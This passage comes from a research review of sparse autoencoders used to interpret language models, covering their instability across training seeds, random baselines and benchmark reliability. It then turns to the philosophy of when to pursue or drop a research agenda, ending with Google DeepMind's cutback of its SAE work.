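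To check whether these breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the entries and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that many latents in a large SAE are compounds, but not that all of them are. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions it was rebuilding. The other 45% could include whatever GPT-2 represents about Einstein but not about other famous German scientists.

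### Different seeds, different latents

Uniqueness is the easiest condition to test, since researchers can train the same SAE twice and compare the results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using SAEs with about 32,000 latents each. Both SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

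The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in another SAE responds to short runs of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two is 0.10. A single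 training run therefore leaves out interpretable latents that another run would have produced.

The percentages depend heavily on the setup. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more often than those that cap the number of active latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when an SAE with only 15 latents was retrained on five seeds, 93.3% of the latents matched on average. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, the share of latents that matched the reference under a strict criterion rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the mismatches, since Paulo and Belrose used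 8 billion tokens.

Agreement between SAEs can also be an artifact of a shared random seed. Another group had matched latents across neighboring layers of the Gemma 2 models, using DeepMind's collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the DeepMind team that all of those SAEs had started from the same seed.

### Attempts to repair the instability

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied what the unmatched latents do. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed, and checked whether each latent in one SAE had a close counterpart in each of the other 95. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of them. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

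Removing the stable latents considerably worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Removing four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their being active less often, had little effect. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable latents.

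Even so, the unstable latents have some structure, since their directions in one run lie in much the same lower-dimensional region as their directions in another. For example, suppose a model uses a plane to represent something, as GPT-2 may do for the days of the week, whose reconstructed activations form a circle. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane, and three directions 120° apart are enough. They work just as well after a rotation of 60°. Each rotated direction is 60° from the nearest original one, a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is below the 0.7 needed for a match, so two SAEs could describe the same plane equally well without any matching latents.

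Gerasimov and colleagues also built more reproducible SAEs by pooling the latents from several runs, keeping the ones that recurred most often and training briefly from there. Reconstruction stayed close to normal. This is a useful repair, but the model doesn't necessarily use the latents that recur.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to fix the training itself. They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because for some dictionaries two equally accurate encoders can activate different latents on the same input. Their method allows latents to take negative values, adds a penalty to keep directions that might be active together close to perpendicular, and uses an encoder that works in five steps instead of one.

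This worked almost perfectly on synthetic data with randomly chosen features. The average similarity between matched directions in different runs rose from 0.61 to 0.999, and the overlap between the sets of active latents rose from 11% to 99.7%. On Pythia-160M, however, the complete version was slightly less stable than the standard design by both measures. A version with only the negative values did best there, raising the similarity from 0.81 to 0.87 and the overlap from 40% to 63%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that good solutions exist for the complete version but training doesn't find them. They treat stability as a minimum requirement, since an SAE that made the same mistake in every run would be perfectly stable.

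### Whether canonical features exist

If a model has no unique set of basic features, then no improvement to SAEs will recover one. Leask and colleagues were uncertain whether such a set exists. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a conditional answer. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the features occur in every combination. Then the list is unique in a strong sense:

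- No other dictionary with M entries can describe every activation exactly with K directions at a time.
- No dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than K.
- A dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K directions for some activations.

They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for both. The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone. Describing that tree takes the combined word plus another that means "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

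Peng and colleagues' theorem assumes that canonical features exist. They acknowledge that it does not prove this, so they tested predictions that follow from the assumption. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for purposes such as search. If a fixed list of features exists, small SAEs should find the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a counterpart in each of five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

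Peng and colleagues also found a latent for the prefix "a" that became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents at a time. Some of the splitting and merging in earlier work may therefore come from forcing SAEs to be too sparse.

This is some evidence for canonical features, but it leaves room for doubt. Two SAEs can share a compound feature as easily as an atomic one, and nearly a third of the small SAE's directions did not persist. The theorem is also weaker when features form a hierarchy. If "cat" never occurs without "animal", the theorem still determines which inputs activate each feature, but no longer determines both directions. The days of the week pose a different problem. If a feature fills a plane, no particular set of directions in it is special, so the canonical unit would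 have to be the plane.

### Looking for known features

Latents could track real structure in a looser sense even if no canonical set exists. Testing this directly requires knowing the real structure, which nobody does for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. Then they trained four SAE designs, each with the right number of latents and the right number active at a time.

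When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps the same number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which control sparsity less rigidly, recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found only 3. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good.

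Some features of real text are far more common than others, so a second experiment gave features different probabilities of being active, from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. With these probabilities, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by learning those and approximating the rest.

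The experiment refutes the idea that an SAE must have found the true features if it reconstructs the data well. How much it counts against SAEs for real models depends on how closely its artificial data resemble real activations. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. But the data also had unusually many active features, one for every five dimensions. The SAEs that the same team most often used for Gemma 2 2B had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14.

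### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

Because real activations have no known ground truth, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of SAE trained with one part random. In the first, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder weights stayed random. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these three.

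Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did little or no better than partly random ones on three tests. On interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a short description, ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and partly random ones 0.87. On probing, which measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, they scored 0.72 and 0.69. The third test was editing, where changing the latents for "Paris" should make the model place the city in Japan without altering its answers about what language people speak there. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 on it and partly random ones 0.73.

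These figures use whichever partly random SAE did best on each test. The full results for one design on Gemma 2 2B are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No partly random SAE matched the trained one on everything. Across several models, layers and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though often by a small margin.

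The SAE whose directions stayed near a random start is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of one of its latents lining up with a given feature is practically zero, but a latent can be useful without lining up exactly. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still align a latent with a feature much more closely than chance would. Partial alignment probably doesn't fully explain the SAE's scores, though. When the researchers raised the required similarity to the starting value to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 to such a feature, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

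### SAEs for language models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had earlier randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In many cases, SAEs from the trained and random models had similar interpretability scores, and both scored well above a control in which each occurrence of a token was replaced with fresh noise.

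The likely reason is that language is already sparse, because any particular word or topic is rare. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D contains their directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of the same sparse features in new directions. A random network can therefore pass on the real structure of the text, and an SAE's latents can describe that structure even though the model hasn't learned it.

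Heap and colleagues first titled their paper with the claim that SAEs can interpret random transformers, which sounds like a judgment on SAEs. They later changed the title to fault the metrics instead, and they reject the conclusion that SAEs capture nothing more from trained models than from random ones. One measurement did show a difference: in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they mostly responded to only one or a few. The interpretability scores did not detect this difference. Such scores had worked better on very small models, where Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random weights.

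Interventions like the one on the Golden Gate Bridge latent do not rely on these scores. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that switching off a token's latent made six language models less likely to produce that token, with SAEs from three families. But even for the same model, a token's latent could be essential in one family and redundant in another, so its effect depended partly on how the SAE was trained.

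### An audit of the standard benchmark

Many comparisons between SAEs rely on *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked whether its scores behave as measures of quality should. A good score should barely change between repeated tests of the same SAE, improve as the SAE trains, differ between SAEs of different quality, and agree with the truth on artificial data.

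Two of the measures failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one class, such as a profession, damages a probe for that class without damaging the probes for other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off latents can remove a bias from a probe, such as an association between doctors and men. When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. At the usual setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. The original *SAEBench* paper had already reported a similar problem with TPP, in which SAEs for a random language model got higher scores than SAEs for a trained one.

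Most of the other measures were too insensitive to differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. The best of the remaining measures was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5. Ghosh and colleagues' results show the same problem. Their SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the 500-million-token reference on several tests, although only 2% of the latents matched in the example above.

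The audit doesn't overturn Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, because they used neither TPP nor SCR. It does affect how to read their probing result, which comes from the five-dataset version of the probing test. Chanin estimates that two single runs of that test must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller, and with three seeds it was not statistically significant. The editing score did better in the audit, as one of the seven that could distinguish similar SAEs.

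### What a tie can mean

The trained SAE can clearly win only if it has learned better features than the partly random one and the score is sensitive to better features. If either or both conditions fail, the result is a tie. A tie therefore rules out only the possibility that both conditions hold and leaves the other three open, which is a simple case of Duhem's problem.

The best way to separate the possibilities would be to test a dictionary known to be good. If it also scored about the same as a partly random SAE, the score would be flawed. Chanin built such a dictionary from the true features of artificial data. Nobody can do this for a real language model, so the ties on real activations remain ambiguous.

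Some of the evidence avoids this problem. The researchers knew the true features in the artificial data, so they could attribute missed features to the SAEs, at least in the setting where TopK's results showed that nearly all of them could be found. The comparison between seeds doesn't depend on a quality score either, because two SAEs trained on the same data can't both have found the unique dictionary if their dictionaries differ.

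### The verdict on each claim

The claim that SAEs recover canonical features is refuted for current SAEs. It required the features to be unique, atomic and complete. Uniqueness fails under ordinary training at the dictionary sizes people use. Atomicity fails for many latents in the large GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues decomposed. Completeness fails for small SAEs and remains untested for the largest ones. A future design might still succeed. Nelson and colleagues achieved near-perfect stability on synthetic data, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

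The claim that latents track real structure now has weaker support. The main evidence for it used to be good reconstruction and high interpretability scores, and neither is enough any longer. The interventions still support the claim, as does the finding that removing stable latents worsens GPT-2's predictions. The claim is probably true of many frequent, stable latents. It is much less certain for rare ones, because SAEs mostly missed rare features in the artificial data and rare latents recur less reliably between training runs with different seeds.

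Whether models that write text have canonical features is untested, since Peng and colleagues worked with embedding models. If such features exist, current SAEs are falling short of an attainable goal, and better training methods are the natural response. If they don't exist, researchers would need a different goal, such as finding reproducible subspaces or a dictionary suited to a particular task. One would expect unstable latents in either case.

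## Deprioritization: when work stops because other work looks better

The tests of SAEs affect what people should believe about them, but they don't settle what anyone should work on. A researcher might think current SAEs miss a model's true concepts and want to build better ones, or think the latents are real and still have something more useful to do.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan separated these two questions in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true. To pursue it is to work on it, for example by making it more precise, applying it to new cases or testing its predictions. According to *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017), Laudan was answering an argument he associated with Thomas Kuhn, Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, that science is irrational because scientists take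 up theories with less evidence behind them than their rivals, or work with two incompatible theories at once. The argument works only if taking up a theory means believing it, and scientists don't have to believe a theory to find out what it can do.

Scientists pursue most new theories before anyone accepts them. A new theory almost always has less evidence than the established one because nobody has had time to collect it, so scientists who worked only on the best-supported theory would never develop a replacement. Scientists also pursue ideas they know are false. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of the Ising model of magnetism, which physicists find worth exploring even though it is a deliberately distorted description of real materials.

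Scientists also commonly accept a theory without pursuing it, and an agenda can run down because it succeeded. McMullin pointed out in 1976 that a well-established theory may offer little further work because scientists have already realized most of its potential.

Laudan proposed that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems so far, and pursue the one that is now solving them fastest. The rule for pursuit has had many critics, including von Eckardt (1990), whose *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* considered whether it was rational to pursue cognitive science. Nyrup objects that the rule relies on past progress, when what matters is future progress. A young tradition may have solved few problems only because it is young.

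Duerr and Fischer add the example of general relativity. After a decade of intensive work from 1915, the field stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, then recovered strongly. They point out that progress can be slow because few people are working in a field. If the remaining physicists then followed Laudan's rule, they would leave, which would slow progress further.

### Peirce's economy of research

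The idea that scientists should budget their effort is about a century older than Laudan's book. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce published a "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" in 1879. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes the note as an economic model for selecting research projects and thinks it may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

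In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), Peirce says that getting rid of a single hypothesis can take the life's work of several able people, while the number of unexamined hypotheses may be infinite. The order in which scientists test them therefore matters a great deal. In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he advises testing a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seems a good deal less likely.

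Peirce considered likelihood only as one factor in how to economize time and money. If a man claimed to be able to turn lead into gold, Peirce would send him away without refuting him, saying, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold."

In *Economy of Research*, a short text from about 1896, Peirce also considered when to stop. He observed that as knowledge of a subject becomes fuller and more precise, each improvement is worth less and costs more, until further work is no longer worth the cost. Someone choosing among several studies should begin with the most rewarding one, continue until its return falls to the initial return of another, and then divide the effort between them.

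Suppose that successive months of work on study A would yield 10, 7, 5 and 3 units of benefit, and that successive months on study B would yield 6, 4 and 2. A researcher following Peirce's rule spends the first two months on A. In the third month, A would yield 5 and B would yield 6, so the researcher switches to B, even though A has gone exactly as planned. After a month on B, the researcher returns to A and continues to alternate between the two.

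The value of more precision also depends on what else is uncertain. In *The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce recalls a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor determined part of the distance with extreme precision, at great expense, but relied on a driver's guess for the rest.

### Recent accounts of what is worth pursuing

Nyrup turns Peirce's economy into a model from decision theory. Suppose that researchers have no settled view on a hypothesis h. If they pursue it, they may end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. They gain by accepting a truth or rejecting a falsehood, lose by doing the reverse, and neither gain nor lose by remaining undecided. In simplified notation, the expected gain is:

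expected gain = P(h) × G₁ + P(not h) × G₀

Here G₁ is the average gain if h is true, and G₀ is the average gain if h is false. Both depend on how easy h is to test.

In an invented example, h is hard to confirm but easy to disprove. If h is true, researchers have a 30% chance of accepting it (worth 10) and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it (worth −10), so G₁ is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If h is false, they have a 90% chance of rejecting it (worth 5) and a 2% chance of wrongly accepting it (worth −10), so G₀ is 4.5 − 0.2 = 4.3. The expected gain is 3.4 when P(h) is 0.5 and about 3.9 when P(h) is 0.2. Here the less likely hypothesis is the better one to test, as Peirce had said of hypotheses that would not take long to eliminate.

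Nyrup leaves costs out of his basic model, since it is unclear whether knowledge and money can be measured on the same scale. Dividing the expected gain by the cost avoids this problem, but a project with a negative expected gain then scores better the more it costs. For example, a project with an expected gain of −6 scores −3 if it costs 2 and −2 if it costs 3. He suggests treating the available resources as a fixed budget and choosing the set of projects with the highest expected gain that the budget allows.

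A project can go unfunded because of its cost, even if it looks as promising as any other. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer (2012), in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, imagine an evaluator who considers theories T₁ and T₃ the most promising, with T₂ somewhat behind. Funding T₃ would take the whole budget, which could instead cover both T₁ and T₂. The evaluator may reasonably fund those two and drop T₃, even though T₃ looks more promising than T₂.

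Being easy to test is a reason to work on a theory, but unlike evidence, it hardly makes the theory more likely to be true, since most testable theories are false. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) argues that testability is still an epistemic reason, not just a practical one, because it helps inquiry succeed. He calls such considerations inquisitive reasons. Some concern the theory itself, such as whether it suggests new experiments, and others concern the social situation, such as how many people are already working on it.

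An observation that a theory cannot explain is evidence against it, but can also be an inquisitive reason to pursue it, because it gives researchers a definite problem to work on. Fleisher's example is Edward Morley, who kept looking for the ether, the medium thought to carry light, after his experiment with Albert Michelson failed to detect it. He never found it, but his attempts greatly improved experimental design.

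If Fleisher is right, a team that leaves an agenda because it would learn more from another has an epistemic reason for leaving, even if it has no new evidence about the first agenda's claims.

Duerr and Fischer also favor weighing benefits against drawbacks, but they doubt that researchers can usually do it by calculation. In their "virtue-economic" account, the benefits are the virtues an idea can reasonably be expected to have after more work, such as fitting the evidence, explaining a lot or connecting separate phenomena. The main drawback is the research effort required, and they treat simplicity and familiarity as rough signs that it will be low. Scientifically competent judges do the weighing, and their judgments must be consistent with those they make in comparable cases. They may still disagree without any of them being irrational.

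Duerr and Fischer also discuss projects that are likely to produce a useful result whatever they find. Before the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the particle or ruled it out. The chance that a project succeeds can therefore be much higher than the chance that its hypothesis is true.

This account is probably closer than Nyrup's to how researchers decide. Its disadvantage is that an outsider can't easily tell which consideration changed when a group of judges changes its mind.

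### A dispute about the ocean floor

Researchers who weigh the same considerations differently may appear to disagree about the evidence. In *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, Lichtenstein (2021) argues that many disputes that seem to be about which theory is more successful are more directly about which one is worth pursuing.

One of his cases concerns the magnetism of the ocean floor. In the early 1960s, geologists were trying to explain magnetic anomalies around mid-ocean ridges. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, combined three ideas:

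- Material rises from the Earth's mantle at a ridge, forms new crust and spreads outward.
- Certain rocks permanently record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they form.
- The field reverses from time to time.

Together, seafloor spreading and reversals of Earth's magnetic field imply that the ocean floor on either side of a ridge should have stripes of alternating magnetic direction. Both ideas were controversial at the time.

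Scientists at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Laboratory resisted the proposal that the sea floor was spreading. Many of the rock and sediment samples taken near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, a lot of them by Lamont's own scientists, seemed too old to come from newly formed crust. Harry Hess, who had originated the idea, concluded that some of the samples were mislabeled or misdated. He was partly right. Retesting showed that one piece of basalt, first dated to about 30 million years, was 3 million years old. But other samples really were older than expected, and geologists later had to complicate the theory to account for them.

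According to Lichtenstein, both sides could have agreed that the samples were a serious problem. They differed over whether a theory had to explain them immediately or could do so later. Lamont's scientists gave priority to the data they were collecting and distrusted hypotheses from other areas of geology. One of them, James Heirtzler, recalled that "we were data-oriented at Lamont" and that sea-floor spreading had not seemed to bear much on their daily work.

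Heirtzler's recollection is imperfect evidence because he gave it after the other side had won. By then, he probably found it more comfortable to remember being busy with other things than being wrong. Lichtenstein accepts that the Lamont scientists also found sea-floor spreading less plausible, and that this affected what they chose to pursue. He claims only that their priorities often had the more direct influence.

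He also distinguishes two meanings of "failed". A theory may have failed in the sense that it has not succeeded so far, or in the sense that it can't go on, as when a business fails. Lack of success so far may be a sign that a theory has no future, but a theory with a poor record can still have good prospects.

### A simple model

The main ways in which an agenda can lose priority appear in a very simple formula:

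net value = p × B − C

Here p is the chance that the agenda succeeds, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the cost of the work. The formula ignores Nyrup's worry about units and measures everything on one scale. Suppose that a team can work on only one agenda at a time and is considering these invented options:

| Option | p | B | C | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda X | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
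| Rival | 0.5 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| Agenda X after its cost falls | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 18 |

At first the team works on X, which has a net value of 10. Then the rival appears, with a net value of 15, and the team switches to it. Nobody has learned anything against X. The expected benefit, p × B, is 20 for both agendas, so the rival leads only because it costs less. If someone then finds a way to reduce X's cost to 2, X leads again with a net value of 18.

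The team can also calculate in advance what would justify returning to X. With the rival at 15, X would again be the better choice if its cost fell below 5, its chance of success rose above 0.25, or the benefit of success rose above 125. The team could publish these reopening conditions when it announces that it is moving on.

Several kinds of change can lead to a demotion:

- **The chance of success falls.** Early results may be disappointing, or an essential collaborator may leave.
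- **The benefit falls.** Someone else may solve the problem by another method, so that a solution from X would add little.
- **The cost rises.** Equipment may become more expensive, or the agenda may reach a stage that needs much more of it.
- **A better rival appears.** X may be exactly as good as before.
- **The deadline moves closer.** X may have a good chance of succeeding in ten years but a poor one of succeeding in two.

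Halving p, halving B or doubling C would each reduce X's original net value to zero. Of these changes, only a lower p could reflect evidence against the agenda's claims, and it doesn't always. For example, a closer deadline reduces the chance of succeeding in time without making any claim less likely to be true.

A demotion also depends on a shortage of people or money. X and its rival both have positive net value, so a team with enough resources should work on both.

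### Is deprioritization just weak refutation?

A skeptic could say that deprioritization differs from refutation mostly in politeness. Researchers usually leave an agenda because its results disappoint them. Disappointing results lower the chance of success, which depends on whether the agenda's claims are true, so deprioritizing the agenda would amount to saying that its claims are probably false.

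Philosophers used to make a similar assumption about how research begins. Nyrup reports that Norwood Russell Hanson and Wesley Salmon, among others, treated a reason for pursuing a hypothesis as a weak reason for accepting it. By the same logic, a reason for dropping a hypothesis would be a weak reason for rejecting it.

To answer the skeptic, p has to be divided into two parts. Let T stand for the agenda's claims being true, and s for the chance of success if they are. If we assume that the agenda can't succeed unless its claims are true, then:

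p = P(T) × s

Suppose P(T) is 0.5 and s is 0.4 for X, which gives the original p of 0.2. The team then discovers that the work needs a skill few people have, and s falls to 0.2. The chance of success halves to 0.1, and X's net value drops from 10 to zero. But P(T) is still 0.5, and the team has no more reason than before to doubt the claims.

Disappointing results are harder to separate. Suppose X has two years to succeed and, if its claims are true, has a 0.2 chance of succeeding in the first year and a 0.2 chance of succeeding in the second. The first year then passes without success. The probability of this was 0.8 if the claims are true and 1 if they are false, so P(T) falls from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the claims are true, the chance of success in the remaining year is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so p is now about 0.11. Had P(T) stayed at 0.5, p would have been 0.125. Most of the fall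 in p from 0.2 therefore comes from having used up half the time, and the rest comes from new doubt about the claims.

In Nyrup's model, evidence for a claim can make it less worth investigating, and evidence against it can make it more so, contrary to another implication of the skeptic's view. Once researchers accept a claim and are certain of it, further tests can only mislead them. New doubts about an accepted claim make it more worth investigating, because researchers may be able to correct a mistake.

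Work can even continue after a refutation. In the 1980s, physicists investigated a possible "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of roughly 100 meters. By the end of 1990, they considered the hypothesis conclusively refuted, but some of them continued the experiments. They already had the equipment, so continuing was cheap, and it let them refine their techniques and look for other deviations from Newton's law at short distances. One could say that they were now pursuing a different hypothesis, but the work was still worth doing after the original claim was refuted.

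The objection is partly right. Researchers who leave because of disappointing results usually have some evidence against the agenda's claims, and such evidence accumulates. If an agenda with true claims had an independent 0.2 chance of success each year, ten years without success would lower P(T) from 0.5 to about 0.1. It would then be misleading for its former supporters to say that nobody had found evidence against it.

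Outsiders may also see that a team has left an agenda without knowing why. The team may have had private information that the claims were false, or it may have found a better opportunity. Its departure is therefore some evidence against the agenda, though usually weak, and a clear statement of its reasons is more informative.

### Why some researchers should stay

If every team reasons the same way from the same evidence, they will all drop a line of work at the same time. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this problem with the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release. He imagines that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two numbers, and once the news spreads,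 every rational chemist switches to the new chemistry (quoted in *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*).

It seems wasteful for a whole community to reverse direction over such a small change. Fleisher makes the same point about the bacterial theory of ulcers. He gives the theory an idealized probability of 0.15 as of 1980, when almost nobody was working on it.

A community can improve its chance of success by dividing its effort between theories. Suppose, using the same probabilities, that theory A has a 0.85 chance of being true and theory B has a 0.15 chance, that exactly one is true, and that ten researchers are available. Each researcher who works on the true theory has an independent chance of 0.5 of establishing it. If all ten work on A, the community's chance of success is about 0.85, because they will almost certainly succeed if A is true and will fail if B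 is. If six work on A and four on B, the chance is about 0.98. The tenth researcher on A would add less than 0.001 to the chance of success, while the first on B would add 0.075.

The advantage depends on how quickly additional researchers become redundant. If each researcher has only a 0.1 chance of establishing the true theory, the community does best with all ten on A. Moving one to B lowers the community's chance of success from about 0.55 to 0.54. A small field working on a hard problem may therefore be right to concentrate on one approach.

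Even if a community would benefit from dividing its effort, individuals may not want to work on the less likely theory. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, distinguishes which distribution of effort is best from how a community can reach it. Fleisher describes one answer to the second question, from Michael Strevens, who defends the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Under this rule, an ambitious scientist may prefer an unpopular theory because there is less competition. Fleisher adds that someone who cares only about the field's progress has a similar reason, since an extra person contributes more where few others are working.

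Kevin Zollman (2010) studied how communities can give up on a good idea too early. In his models, researchers choose between methods, try the one they currently think better and learn from each other's results. If early results are misleading, everyone may abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would show it was better. His best-known example is the research on whether bacteria cause peptic ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reexamines the usual view that Palmer's study was the main reason for abandoning the bacterial hypothesis.

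Zollman's remedy is "transient diversity", in which researchers keep working on different options for a while but eventually converge. As quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he found that a community can achieve this by limiting the information that researchers receive from each other, or by having researchers who begin with extreme opinions and are slow to change them. Doing both makes the diversity last too long and produces a worse outcome than doing either alone. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* likewise warns that the mechanisms that protect neglected ideas can also delay agreement on successful ones.

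A group can stay diverse even when its members know of better solutions and are willing to switch. *Better than Best* simulates two kinds of group. In one, members always adopt the best solution they know of. In the other, each member adopts a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own. The second kind can end up with better results because its members don't all switch to the same solution at once.

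Šešelja and colleagues distinguish between what is worth pursuing for an individual and for a community. A team can leave an agenda and still hope that others continue it, as the DeepMind team did when it cut back on SAEs but said that not everyone should stop working on them.

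## Why Google DeepMind cut back its sparse autoencoder research

When Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they were cutting back on SAEs, they relied on an experiment of their own and several by other researchers. They already thought current SAEs were far from recovering a canonical set of concepts and doubted that such a set existed. These doubts alone did not persuade them to stop, because an approximate picture of a model could still be enough to debug a strange failure or notice deception. They wanted to know whether work on SAEs was making progress toward those uses.

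### The bet

The team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually serve such ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. So it looked for a downstream task that had an objective measure of success, mattered to other people, and might give SAEs an advantage. It would then compare SAEs with well-implemented baselines on that task.

The team would have counted it as a good sign even if SAEs had only come close to the baseline, as long as they worked in a clearly different way. If SAEs failed, the experiment would still provide a test for later ones. *SAEBench* had already adopted an earlier experiment, on removing knowledge from models, as such a test.

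The bet's weak point is its assumption that if a tool will be useful later, it should already be somewhat useful now. A tool may have to reach a certain quality before it is useful at all, just as an aircraft with 90% of the lift it needs can't take off. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels acknowledge that many great scientific advances took years to produce results, and they think it is reasonable to keep working toward a better form of SAE. But Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who criticized the team's choice of task, accepted the assumption. He had long thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

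### Detecting harmful intent

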